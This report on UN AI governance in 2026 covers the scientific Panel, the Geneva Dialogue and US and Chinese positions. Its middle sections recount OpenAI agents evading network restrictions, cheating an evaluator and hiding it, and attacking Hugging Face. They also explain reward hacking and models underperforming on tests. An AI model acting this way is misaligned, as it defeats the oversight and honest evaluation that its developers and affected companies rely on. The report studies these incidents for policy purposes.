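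Finally, the members counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, citing a database of risk mitigations from the MIT AI Risk Initiative. They found these instruments fragmented, "concentrated at the corporate level" and seldom able to measure real-world effects. This suggests that most are voluntary, since a company can usually rewrite its own safety policy, but the members did not draw that conclusion. The total is a poor guide to how much regulation exists, because they counted types of tool rather than laws in force.

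### Evidence that comes too late

The members called the central problem an "evidence dilemma". Governments want evidence before they impose costly rules, but AI changes faster than researchers can study it, so the chance to act may have passed by the time the evidence is clear. The dilemma is worse where developers control access to the evidence. The members noted that companies largely design the safety evaluations of their own models and government experts mostly receive the test data companies choose to share.

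This dilemma leaves open which way governments should err. Supporters of limits can argue that a few years' delay does little harm compared with losing control of a system that nobody can recall. Opponents can answer that the same reasoning would justify restricting almost any new technology before anyone had shown serious harm. At the launch, Bengio advised choosing policies that would work in several possible futures, including one where progress stalls soon. Governments could apply that principle by agreeing now on a binding limit that takes effect only if specified evidence appears, such as a confirmed case of an AI agent copying itself to outside computers and resisting removal. They would then not need to negotiate the limit after the evidence appeared.

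The Panel soon faced the dilemma itself. The examples of disobedient AI in its 1 July report came from laboratories. By then, AI agents at OpenAI had already begun to evade their restrictions, but the public did not know. On 16 July, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, announced that it had suffered an unusually automated cyberattack. It had gone to the police without knowing who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that its own models had carried out the attack during a test of their ability to exploit vulnerable software (Booth, 2026, *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*).

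### The September brief

The Panel's first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, is about this incident. It covers May to July 2026 and draws on disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face and an independent investigation by METR. No human directed the agents' individual steps. The agents bypassed network restrictions and communicated between test runs that OpenAI had meant to keep separate. They cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, and they compromised parts of both companies' systems.

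The members attributed the behaviour partly to how developers train agents. In reinforcement learning, a developer rewards an agent for a high score on a task, and the agent becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned the score. If the developer rewards it for passing software tests, it may learn to exploit a flaw in the tests instead of writing working software. Researchers call this reward hacking. In reward tampering, the agent interferes with the process that calculates the score. Either can lead to misalignment, in which a system pursues goals that conflict with its developers' or users' intentions.

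Bengio named three conditions that researchers had long feared in combination: an AI system has a goal that conflicts with people's intentions, it has enough ability to act on that goal, and its surroundings fail to stop it. "This summer, all three came together in a real system," he said in the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026). Loss of control here means that humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. OpenAI's agents fit the definition only in part, because people did stop them. The Panel argued that this does not guarantee people could stop more capable agents, which may conceal their activity better. It did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when it might happen.

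The members observed that AI failures can spread across companies and countries, and that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to detect every emerging pattern. These two observations support international action more directly than anything in the July report. Both are reasons for states to report incidents to one another, which the General Assembly left out of the 2025 resolution. The members also reviewed how aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity manage high risks, and presented these methods as options for governments.

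The brief appeared two months after OpenAI's disclosure, which is fast for a scientific body. When the members mentioned planned topics in July, they included the environment, child safety and governance instruments, but not loss of control. The Panel can therefore change course quickly, even though the Assembly dropped the word "timely" from its mandate. However, thematic briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than annual reports, according to Oweke, in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, and the Panel released this one as an "advance unedited version". It was still the only brief on the Panel's website at the end of September.

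### Misaligned agents or a careless company?

In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) rejected the brief's diagnosis and argued that OpenAI's system did what its developers had built it to do. They said the company had given agents a fixed goal, removed the legitimate options and enforced its norms weakly, which made harmful shortcuts the logical choice. They also argued that the Panel had presented a failure of security and oversight as a technical mystery, and had paid too little attention to legal liability, which already gives governments grounds to act.

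Tucker and colleagues also objected to the brief's language. The Panel members said that words such as "cheat" and "try" were shorthand and did not imply humanlike minds, but elsewhere in the brief they wrote that agents "willingly took the risk of getting no reward at all" for the benefit of the group. Tucker and colleagues replied that an agent's written reasoning reflects its training data and input, and that readers should not treat it as a record of motives.

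In November, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) made a related point in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*. They warned that talk of rogue agents could draw attention away from management's decisions and so obstruct the investigations of the incident that a US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general were then conducting.

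The critics are right that somebody at OpenAI chose the goals, the tools and the network settings, and the Panel accepted much of this criticism. In its press release it named neglected cybersecurity as the immediate lesson, and in its brief it traced the agents' behaviour to "deliberate corporate choices about training, evaluation and deployment". Negligence by the company and the difficulty of controlling the system are compatible explanations.

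The remedy depends on the cause. If poor containment was the main cause, national courts and regulators could deal with most of the problem by making developers pay for damage and isolate their tests properly. If training methods tend to produce agents that evade containment, better isolation may fail as agents improve, and the case for limiting training or capability is stronger. Liability also works poorly for the worst outcomes. The members noted that losses might be too large for a single firm to cover, and a victim abroad may struggle to sue. Tucker and colleagues thought it unwise to base policy on scenarios that scientists contest. The members acknowledged in the brief that some experts find human extinction from AI plausible, others consider it highly unlikely, and no reliable estimate exists.

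### How independent is the Panel?

Tucker, Dignum and three colleagues from Umeå University in Sweden had already criticised the July report a week after it came out. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* (2026), they argued that the Panel had not demonstrated its independence from either industry or governments, though they stressed that they had no evidence of capture. Dignum sat on the Advisory Body that proposed the Panel, so is hardly an opponent of the whole idea.

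Funding was one of their concerns. The Panel named its donors as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, which Tucker and colleagues describe as "rooted in technology-sector wealth". It did not publish the amounts or any conditions. The 2025 resolution requires members to disclose their interests, but the report contained no declarations that outsiders could check. The European Medicines Agency, by comparison, puts its experts' declarations in a searchable database. The Panel's omission matters because four of the 40 members hold their main jobs at large American technology companies, according to Oweke. Members have promised, as UN experts on mission, not to take instructions from any government or other source, which covers orders from an employer but does not remove any financial stake in the employer's success.

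The table compares the critics' five proposals with what the Panel had published in July.

| Proposal | In the July report | What the critics want in addition |
|---|---|---|
| Explain the method | A statement that the text reflects broad consensus | A definition of consensus and an account of how members rank topics |
| Open up deliberations | The number of meetings and the names of support staff | Meeting summaries, evidence submissions and responses to outside experts |
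| Show disagreement | Diverging economic forecasts and a list of gaps in the evidence | Competing views on contested issues, with a stated level of confidence |
| Manage interests and money | The names of four donors | Amounts, conditions, members' declarations and a standing committee on conflicts |
| Separate science from politics | Drafting staff who answer to the Panel on content | Pooled funding and a firewall between the scientists and the UN's digital office |

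Most of these changes would require little money, and publishing members' interests would do the most to reduce suspicion of industry influence. Pooled funding is harder to arrange because the Assembly gave the Panel no money of its own.

Other parts of the critique are less convincing. Tucker and colleagues wrote that the report emphasizes frontier AI and catastrophic risk and covers the harms of existing systems in much less depth. Yet five of the report's eight main findings concern unequal access, neglected languages, the conditions for useful AI, disinformation and human rights. The subject of the September brief better supports this complaint. Tucker and colleagues also said it was unclear whether governments filter the Panel's work, although the members had stated in the report that they exercised full discretion over its content.

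Their criticism of the evidence is harder to dismiss. Panel members warned against relying on developers' own assessments, but much of their account of AI's ability to find software flaws comes from Anthropic's reports on its Mythos model. Companies may exaggerate what a product can do or play down its dangers, so any error could go in either direction. This objection applies less to the figures on computing power and task length, which come from outside researchers.

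Oweke has nearly the opposite worry about governments, arguing that although political interference can ruin a scientific body's credibility, complete isolation can make its findings irrelevant to policymakers. Before joining the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, Oweke represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in the UN's AI negotiations. The bloc wanted governments to give the Panel some administrative guidance and to have a larger role in nominating experts. Richer countries fiercely opposed any channel for political influence.

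States set the rules of procedure for the UN's climate and biodiversity panels, but they adopted none for the AI Panel, so its leaders must write their own. Oweke attributes this to political expediency, because governments could not agree on detailed rules. If the Panel's members set strict rules on evidence, review and conflicts of interest, they could gain credibility with scientists and governments. Without such rules, a government that dislikes a future warning will find it easy to attack the Panel's procedure.

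### Why the co-chairs refuse to recommend

Reporters pressed the co-chairs on this at the July launch. One asked why the Panel had not called for an international body to examine new models before their release. Bengio answered that making recommendations was not the Panel's role. The question was topical because in June a US export-control directive had forced Anthropic to disable two models worldwide for 18 days.

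Bengio gave a philosophical reason for leaving prescriptions out of the report, in addition to the political one he had already given the General Assembly. He said that facts and preferences are different things, and "when they mix, the truth gets distorted". People can agree on how often a model disobeys while disagreeing about how much risk to accept in return for better medicine. On this view, the Panel should settle the first question, and governments should debate the second at the Dialogue. Ressa added that a report without prescriptions is usable "in Washington and Beijing and Manila".

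A reporter from the news agency AFP objected that climate scientists had spent decades describing a danger while governments did too little. Bengio replied that scientists, including both co-chairs, remain free to campaign outside the Panel. This separation keeps the Panel's texts neutral but may not protect its reputation. A government that rejects Bengio's public views on AI can use them to discount the Panel's findings.

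In practice the Panel does not clearly separate describing from prescribing. The members wrote in the preliminary report that agentic AI "demands action" and that companies need legal incentives to develop safer systems. They also called a UN platform "one promising option" for regular talks between developers, governments and scientists. No government appears to have lost much by this, but it would be controversial if members took the same latitude with a numerical limit on training.

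### Could the Panel supply a treaty's thresholds?

Setting a threshold requires both a factual judgement and a political one. Suppose governments wanted to ban the release of any model that could help an amateur break into a power grid. Scientists could estimate how often a particular model succeeds, but governments would have to decide whether one success in a hundred attempts is tolerable. The Panel's mandate therefore allows it to set out several thresholds, with the likely benefits and drawbacks of each.

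The state of the science is a greater obstacle to binding limits than the ban on prescribing. The July report names no test score or amount of computing power above which a model becomes dangerous. The members found that leading developers have begun to restrict models that exceed certain risk thresholds, but that the companies define these thresholds themselves, without standard tests or outside verification. A treaty that adopted those thresholds would therefore let the companies set their own limits.

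Test scores also go out of date quickly. On CyberGym, which tests whether an agent can reproduce known flaws in real software, the best result rose from 22.6 to 83.1 per cent in about a year. A limit set at 50 per cent would have seemed distant at the start of that year, but the leading systems would have exceeded it by the end. Because models can recognise tests and underperform on them, a developer could honestly report a low score for a dangerous system.

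The members concluded that evaluators should examine the whole deployed system, including its tools, users and surroundings, even though computing power is easier to count. OpenAI's agents needed both a capable model and a way out of their environment to reach Hugging Face. A limit on training compute alone would not address the way out, so negotiators would probably want rules on containment as well.

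Governments can ask the Panel to compare possible thresholds, as its members wrote that they stand ready "to take on new tasks as set by Member States". This would give governments the kind of connection to the Panel that Oweke considers necessary, though Tucker and colleagues would want to know who had set the question. Since the members can only review existing research, their answer would be much more useful if governments also required developers to let independent evaluators test their strongest models and publish the results.

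## What did governments say at the first Dialogue, and what comes next?

The Panel's co-chairs presented their preliminary report to governments in Geneva on 6 July 2026, at the opening of the first Dialogue. Bengio told delegates that the report contained no specific policy recommendations and that "this will be your role to play", according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*. Over the two days, a few governments called for binding international rules on AI, but none of them named a limit on frontier AI. Far more governments asked for computing power, training and money.

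### How the meeting worked

Ambassadors Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia chaired the Dialogue. They organised it around four themes:

- the social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications of AI;
- AI divides between countries;
- safe, secure and trustworthy AI, including the compatibility of different approaches;
- human rights, transparency, accountability and human oversight.

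Each theme had its own session. Governments also gave speeches in a plenary on "harnessing the benefits of AI for all". Ministers had three minutes each, while heads of state and speakers for groups of countries had five. Microphones switched off automatically at the limit, cutting off several speakers' closing lines. On the second day the Co-Chairs apologised to delegations that had not had a turn. Camelli and de Mooij had warned in January against "two days of scripted national statements", and the government plenary came close to that. In the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), five civil society coalitions complained that governments and other participants had few opportunities to talk to each other directly.

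A government that did not mention limits did not necessarily oppose them, especially in a session about benefits. Three minutes is enough time for a minister to name a priority, but hardly enough to explain a treaty. The meeting also took place two weeks before OpenAI revealed that its models had attacked Hugging Face, so no speaker could respond to that incident.

Accounts of the attendance differ. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports the Co-Chairs' official count of more than 3,000 participants, delegations from 163 countries, over 60 ministers and more than 1,000 organisations. The EU's diplomatic service gave a figure of over 4,200 participants from more than 170 countries in *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (EEAS, 2026). The higher figure may count registrations, since the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, told the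 opening session that more than 4,000 people had registered. Even on the lower count, delegations came from roughly five out of six UN members.

### Governments put capacity first

The Co-Chairs consulted governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups for six months before the meeting, and received more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. Capacity-building means helping countries acquire the skills, computers and institutions they need to use and regulate AI.

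*The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) reports that more than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa, and that civil society sent the largest share. People chose whether to respond, so the rankings can't be read as an opinion poll. Someone who ranked safety first may have been thinking of protecting children or of biased software rather than frontier AI.

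The split still matters because only governments will take part in the consultations on common understandings. If they follow their own ranking, they will put training and finance ahead of safety.

### Who asked for binding rules?

Eswatini made one of the clearest requests. Its prime minister, Russell Dlamini, said that voluntary principles "are important, but they are not enough". He wanted legal frameworks enforceable within countries and across borders, with auditable rules and remedies for people who are harmed. He also said that AI systems should not "determine their own growth path outside clear human authority", which comes close to the concern about AI that improves itself. But he proposed no threshold, treaty or institution, and the safeguards he listed concerned privacy, cybersecurity, data protection and critical infrastructure.

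Luxembourg's prime minister, Luc Frieden, said governments must be prepared to set "binding international rules" wherever voluntary principles fall short. He had just discussed AI in warfare, so it is unclear whether he also meant civilian systems. Georgia's president, Mikheil Kavelashvili, called for a "robust international legal architecture" and mentioned existential risks, but did not say what the law should forbid.

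On the second day, Mali's minister asked for a framework with clear international rules, mainly to protect each country's control over its own data. Bahrain's minister said his country was leading "exploratory work" towards a study for a "global AI treaty initiative" with the Digital Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body. Bahrain had not yet started the study, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, and the minister promised respect for "national policy priorities". Of these five governments, only Bahrain's mentioned a treaty on AI.

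Guterres asked for "common baselines for frontier systems" and common methods to evaluate and verify their risks. He also used the phrase "red lines", but applied it to human rights and to decisions in justice, healthcare and policing, which he said humans must make. He wanted international law to ban only one technology, autonomous weapons, and he acknowledged that the Dialogue was about civilian AI.

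Civil society groups were more specific. The five coalitions asked the Co-Chairs to call for prohibitions or moratoria on several uses of AI, including biometric mass surveillance, harmful social scoring and manipulative design. They also listed AI systems that meaningfully increase chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. This item is the most relevant to frontier AI, because a general-purpose model could increase these threats even if no one designed it to.

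Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced AI, spoke in the closing panel. He said leading companies were using their own AI to speed up AI development, and that some of their leaders would like to slow down but felt unable to because of commercial and geopolitical competition. He wanted international cooperation to relieve that pressure. This is an argument for limiting all competitors at once, although he did not propose such a limit.

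### Who asked for access?

The Group of 77 and China called AI "first and foremost, a development issue". The bloc asked for technology transfer, permanent support for capacity-building, and ways to finance that support. It said the Dialogue's success would depend on whether more developing countries gained access to knowledge, infrastructure, money and partnerships. It supported transparency and human oversight, but wanted them to come with practical help and respect for each country's "policy space", meaning its freedom to choose its own rules.

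Other speakers explained why they put access first. Uganda's minister said Africa had less than one per cent of the world's AI computing power. Malawi's minister said poorer countries lack resources but must meet the same standards as rich ones, so they have to "accept unacceptable risks or be left behind". Indonesia's minister summed up her country's principle as "capacity before compliance". The minister from the Maldives, which has about half a million people, asked the countries with frontier AI to build it "as a bridge, not as a wall".

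Zambia, speaking for a group of countries that promotes cooperation on AI capacity-building, went further and claimed for all countries an "equal right to design, develop, deploy, and use AI". This would be hard to reconcile with a universal cap on training. Such a cap would at first restrict only a few companies, mostly in the United States and China, but it would also stop any country that later wanted to catch up. A government that feared permanent exclusion could cite the equal right against the cap. The group also asked countries to share risk assessment tools and safety testing data, which negotiators would need for any limit.

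Poorer countries could therefore accept restrictions on the most dangerous systems in exchange for computing power and expertise for safer ones. The Group of 77 and China asked for help in carrying out safety principles, which is compatible with such a bargain, but it did not offer to accept limits in return.

### Who avoided the question, and who argued against restraint?

The EU has binding rules on AI at home but did not propose any for the world. In its written statement (EEAS, *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, 2026), the EU warned against a "race to the bottom" and said recent developments in frontier AI showed the importance of timely information-sharing. The transcript of the speech by its representative, Roberto Viola, contains neither passage, perhaps because of the time limit. The EU's measure of success was modest: more clarity about opportunities and challenges,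 and a willingness to continue working together.

Britain's minister said the UN should build shared evidence, maintain principles and help countries gain access to support. The Dutch minister wanted national frameworks to work together, but not "one rulebook for the world". Neither minister asked for binding limits or ruled them out.

Some speakers argued against restraint more directly. El Salvador's vice president, whose country co-chaired the meeting, said the challenge was "not one of slowing technological progress". Katie Strickland, a White House adviser, said voluntary cooperation between government and industry was the only approach to AI security agile enough to keep up. The United States was therefore present at a low level, although Aneja and Gupta describe it as absent from Geneva. China's ambassador, Jia Guide, spoke in the session on AI divides, according to *Ambassador Jia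 Guide Delivers Remarks on “Bridging AI Divides”* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

| Speaker | Main requests | Position on binding rules |
|---|---|---|
| Group of 77 and China | Finance, technology transfer and capacity-building | Supported safety principles, with room for national policy; proposed no limits |
| European Union | Independent evidence and continued cooperation | Described its own rules; proposed no international ones |
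| Eswatini | Computing access, skills and respect for cultural differences | Wanted rules enforceable within and across borders |
| Maldives | Digital foundations, long-term training and compatible systems | Did not address the question |
| United States | Faster and wider adoption of AI | Preferred voluntary cooperation with industry |

*Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), by three legal scholars, compares the governments' written statements. Those from the Group of 77 and China, Türkiye and Japan did not mention human rights, while those from the EU, Australia and Uruguay did. Uruguay also delivered the Group of 77 and China's statement, so the omission there does not reflect every member's views. The paper concludes that universal access to AI was the only recurring theme on which governments might make commitments. It found that the statements offered "very little in terms of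 a relevant forum" for preventing AI development from endangering peace or security.

### What the Co-Chairs recorded

The Co-Chairs published an 18-page summary on 8 September. According to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, they saw "four areas of emerging convergence":

- AI holds promise for development, provided that people weigh its opportunities against its risks and that countries build capacity as well as gain access.
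- Gaps in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills affect which countries can benefit, so sustained investment and cooperation are essential.
- Human rights, and in particular the protection of children, matter throughout the life cycle of an AI system.
- Governing AI takes cooperation among governments, companies and others, for which the UN offers a "distinctive convening platform".

These four areas roughly follow the meeting's four themes, but the fourth keeps only one part of the theme of safe, secure and trustworthy AI, its concern with compatible approaches. The word "safety" appears in none of the four. The Co-Chairs were describing where governments seemed to agree, so the omission is better evidence of weak agreement on safety than of weak interest in it.

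Firm rules may come sooner for child protection than for frontier AI. Guterres proposed a pledge under which companies would have to prove that an AI system is safe before children can use it. UNESCO's director-general said the agency had begun considering a new global instrument to protect children and young people from harm by AI and other digital technologies. A pledge is voluntary, and UNESCO has not settled on a treaty. But if governments accepted that developers must prove safety before release, supporters of limits could argue for applying the same principle to frontier AI.

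The Co-Chairs also acknowledged that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance". "Institutional forms" includes whether AI needs a new organisation or a treaty at all, so governments have not yet agreed on the kind of outcome they want. In *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026), Joris de Mooij sees this as the central tension of a universal process, in which the participation of every country makes the results legitimate but pulls them towards the lowest common denominator.

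### The "Dialogue of Dialogues"

The meeting's closing plenary was titled "Dialogue of Dialogues", and the programme described it as a moderated exchange on what participants had heard. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) uses the phrase for a more ambitious proposal, in which the UN would connect existing initiatives instead of creating a regulator. Small coalitions of governments, companies and researchers would develop common standards, for example on detecting deepfakes, and other countries could adopt them later.

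Costa Rica suggested a first goal for 2027, which it called "minimum viable interoperability". Countries would agree on terms, comparable risk categories, consistent documentation, compatible incident reports and ways to evaluate AI in several languages. A developer in Kenya could then test a model once and show the results to regulators in both Brazil and Europe.

Chatham House concludes, correctly, that the approach "cannot impose binding constraints on the US or China" and would help most among other countries. A network of voluntary initiatives has nothing to enforce. Chatham House also compares the approach with the UN's aviation and health agencies, but these have legal powers that the Dialogue lacks. For example, the aviation agency adopts safety standards, and states must follow them or formally declare that they do not.

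Costa Rica's goal could still help negotiators later. They could not write a threshold for dangerous capabilities into a treaty if each country classified risks differently, and they would learn from incident reports where existing safeguards had failed. But compatible rules are not necessarily strict, since two countries could use identical reporting forms and both allow the same dangerous training run.

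### From Geneva to the Compact review

On 16 October 2026 the President of the General Assembly appointed Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of the Republic of Korea as Co-Chairs for 2027, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Saint Kitts and Nevis is one of the UN's smallest members, and the Republic of Korea hosted an AI summit in 2024. Unlike their predecessors, Williams and Cha must lead consultations in which governments try to agree on common understandings.

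In November, de Mooij advised them to use the Panel's findings to guide those consultations. He wrote in the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) that the task would shape the choice of themes and the preparations and set a precedent for the Dialogue's future beyond its current mandate.

Guterres, who has been the most prominent supporter of both bodies, finishes his term as Secretary-General on 31 December 2026. His successor cannot abolish the Dialogue, because the General Assembly created it, but Chatham House warns that it could become a lower priority. The timing adds to this risk, because the UN's digital office, which is part of the Secretary-General's staff, is taking over coordination of the 2027 meeting from the UN's telecommunications agency and UNESCO.

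The second Dialogue takes place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, alongside a UN forum on science and technology for development. The Panel's next annual report is due to inform the Dialogue. The General Assembly session that will hold the Compact review opens four months later, in September. The common understandings will feed into that review, so governments may keep negotiating them after May.

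According to Tanner and colleagues, participants in a July discussion at the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, said that the Dialogue's mandate currently covers only one more meeting. The 2025 resolution describes the Dialogue as annual and sets no end date, so this is disputable. In practice, the Compact review will probably determine whether there is a third meeting, and in what form.

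Speakers in Geneva had different expectations for May. Guy Ryder, the UN's under-secretary-general for policy, wanted governments to establish what they needed to do, but did not expect "a fully fledged agreement around governance". Namibia's minister, Emma Theofelus, hoped for a flexible framework that small states could use as a template for national laws. Tallinn doubted that a yearly process could keep pace with AI, which already changes every quarter.

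### What wording would be a step towards limits?

Governments cannot set a binding limit in the common understandings, but they could make one easier to negotiate by agreeing on which systems are dangerous, who should measure the danger and who should start talks. The table gives example wording for five subjects.

| Subject | Wording that would change little | Wording that would be a step towards limits |
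|---|---|---|
| Danger | "AI presents both opportunities and risks" | "States should not permit the release of AI systems that developers cannot reliably control" |
| Thresholds | "Governments will share good practice in assessing risk" | "Governments ask the Panel to compare thresholds for dangerous capabilities by March 2028" |
| Incidents | "Developers should be transparent" | "Governments will report serious AI incidents to each other through a common channel" |
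| Verification | "Trust between countries is essential" | "Governments will begin technical work on how to verify limits on large training runs" |
| Follow-up | "The discussion should continue" | "Governments recommend that the General Assembly open negotiations on a binding agreement" |

Incident reporting is probably the most achievable of these steps. Costa Rica's proposal included compatible reports, and the EU's written statement supported information-sharing. The attack on Hugging Face has since shown how an incident at one company can harm another. A request to the Panel would also be fairly easy, because the Panel already publishes thematic briefs between its annual reports. The follow-up would matter most, because without it nobody would be responsible for turning the other four steps into law.

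Guterres used the phrase "red lines" for human decisions in courts and hospitals, and the civil society coalitions used it for a much longer list. So governments would have to say which systems or uses they meant, what states should prohibit and how anyone would check.

Some wording could make limits harder to achieve. If governments affirmed an unqualified equal right to develop AI, a state could later cite it against a cap on training. Adding "subject to internationally agreed safety limits" could prevent this. A statement that only voluntary measures can keep up with AI would also be an obstacle.

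The 2025 resolution asks governments "to agree" on the common understandings. At the UN this usually means consensus, so one determined government could block any of the stronger wording. Supporters of that wording could then put their own text to a vote in the General Assembly during the Compact review. They might win, but a text adopted against the votes of the states where companies train frontier AI would do little to restrain those companies.

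## Would the United States and China accept limits made at the UN?

To work, any limit on frontier AI would have to be followed in the United States and China, where companies train nearly all of it. The United States sponsored the UN General Assembly's first AI resolution in 2024 and now argues that the UN should not govern AI. China calls the UN the main channel for AI governance but has not said which AI systems it would forbid its own companies to build.

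### How the US position changed

In March 2024, under President Joe Biden, the US sponsored resolution 78/265 on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI. More than 120 countries co-sponsored it, including China, and the General Assembly adopted it without a vote. Some accounts confuse it with the 2025 resolution, which the US did not sponsor. Most of the 2024 text is about using AI for development, but it also calls on states not to use AI systems that cannot operate in compliance with human rights law. The US had therefore proposed a UN text that asked governments to give up certain AI systems, although the request is only a recommendation and covers the use of AI systems, not their training.

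The two countries swapped roles that July, when China sponsored a resolution on capacity-building and the US co-sponsored it. In December 2024 the US convened the Security Council's second formal meeting on AI, according to the *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025) from Security Council Report, an independent research group that follows the Council.

Donald Trump's second administration took office in January 2025 and let the 2025 resolution pass without a vote that August. On 24 September, the US told the Security Council that "we totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control", as the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’* records. Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook* identifies the speaker as Michael Kratsios, head of the White House science and technology office, and reports that the US preferred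 to work with like-minded nations.

Accounts of the speech differ by one word. In the UN's version, Kratsios rejected centralised control "in" global governance of AI, which would leave room for looser forms of governance. The Stimson Center, an American think tank, quotes the US as rejecting centralised control "and" global governance. Later US statements fit Stimson's version better.

Kratsios also raised objections that apply outside the UN. He said that overregulation stifles innovation and makes it more likely that AI will serve "tyranny and conquest", and he listed "so-called 'existential risks'" among the ideological fixations that endanger progress. A government with these views has little reason to want limits from any venue.

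A month later, in its *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025), the US told the Assembly's disarmament committee that AI "will increase confidence in arms control agreements". It was interested in what AI could do for other agreements, and said in the same statement that it was committed to leading in AI.

### The vote of 12 February 2026

The US asked for a recorded vote when the Secretary-General's list of 40 Panel members came before the Assembly. The Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. Only the US and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 UN members did not vote. American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China.

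The US representative registered a "strong objection" to the Panel "as currently constituted" and called both the Panel and the Dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She said the UN should return to its core missions of peace and security, human rights and humanitarian assistance. The Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) names her as Lauren Lovelace, a counsellor at the US mission, and quotes her as saying the US would not cede authority to bodies that "may be influenced by authoritarian regimes". She also complained that the UN had chosen the members in a "non-transparent way".

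Ukraine supported the Panel but abstained because it objected to the Russian member, Andrei Neznamov, an expert in AI regulation and ethics. Its representative said Neznamov had close links to Russian institutions, including a managing role at a leading state-owned bank, and might therefore have a conflict of interest. Ukraine also joined the statement in which the EU and its partners welcomed the Panel.

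The 117 governments approved a list of 40 names, so their votes are not evidence that they want limits on AI. But the US could not persuade its allies to reject even a body of scientists with no power to make rules. Two American scientists still joined the Panel: Vipin Kumar, who works on data mining and high-performance computing, and the linguist Martha Palmer.

Tanner and colleagues report that the US then took part in the first Dialogue in July only at working level, and that its speaker emphasised adoption and economic growth.

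### The US case at its strongest

The US has made three objections, to do with sovereignty, competence and cost, and each is stronger than the short speeches make it sound.

The Assembly cannot bind the US, and a treaty binds only the states that join. Sovereignty is still a concern because rules can also spread without consent. Suppose the Panel published a finding on dangerous capabilities, governments adopted it in the common understandings, and Brazil and India then made it a condition for selling AI in their markets. American companies selling there would have to follow a standard that their own government had never accepted. Because the Assembly gives each state one vote, most of the governments that shaped the standard would have no frontier developer and would bear little of the cost of complying.

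Lovelace's point about authoritarian regimes adds to this, because the traceability rule that the Advisory Body floated would help an injured patient sue in one country but could help the police find a dissident in another.

The objection on competence is partly practical, since an American official could fairly ask what a UN body would add. The Panel's members are unpaid and have no right to test a model. The US government has better access. Tanner and colleagues report that its Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI before release. In June 2026 Trump also signed an executive order setting up a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government up to 30 days' access to the most capable models before releasing them.

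A limit would also burden the US first, because it has about three quarters of the known computing power in the largest AI clusters. Lovelace called AI one of the technologies "that will determine economic and strategic competition in the twenty-first century". If the US obeyed a cap on training and a rival secretly broke it, the US would lose its lead. Cheating might also be easier to discover in the US than in China, because US employees talk to journalists and US companies sue each other.

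The argument that limits would put a country at a disadvantage is the most persuasive of the three, but it is an objection to limits that nobody can verify. A limit that inspectors could check would restrain the country's rival as well. The US has also shown that it will accept some disadvantage when it makes the decision itself, since its export-control directive of June 2026 forced Anthropic to disable two models.

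None of these objections applies well to the Panel, which reviews existing research and is barred from recommending anything. The argument on competence also weakened in September 2026, when France brought frontier AI to the Security Council as a matter of peace and security. The US objected there too, although peace and security was one of the core missions Lovelace had told the UN to concentrate on.

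### What China wants from the UN

At the same Security Council debate in September 2025, China's vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, called for the UN to be "the main channel for global AI governance" and said the Council was "duty-bound" to help, according to *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the Security Council's High-level Meeting* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025). He said countries must keep to the "bottom line" of peaceful use, security and "controllability". He also opposed "unilateralism and protectionism", a phrase Chinese officials usually use for measures such as US restrictions on chip exports.

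Ma did not define controllability, or say who would test for it and what would happen to a system that failed. Taken literally, the word sounds close to what supporters of limits want. Governments would have to forbid any system that its developers could not reliably control, and the Panel has found that science cannot yet guarantee control over AI agents.

China has been much more definite about development. After the February vote, its representative urged the Panel to make capacity-building a "core issue" and to reflect the needs of countries at different stages of development. The Group of 77 and China, the bloc China speaks with at the UN, holds the same position, which is popular with most member states. The position also benefits Chinese companies, which can supply the models and equipment that poorer countries ask for.

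China has given up little so far by supporting the UN, since neither the Panel nor the Dialogue can make rules. By opposing them, the US lets China appear as the defender of international cooperation without making a concession.

### Two rival groups

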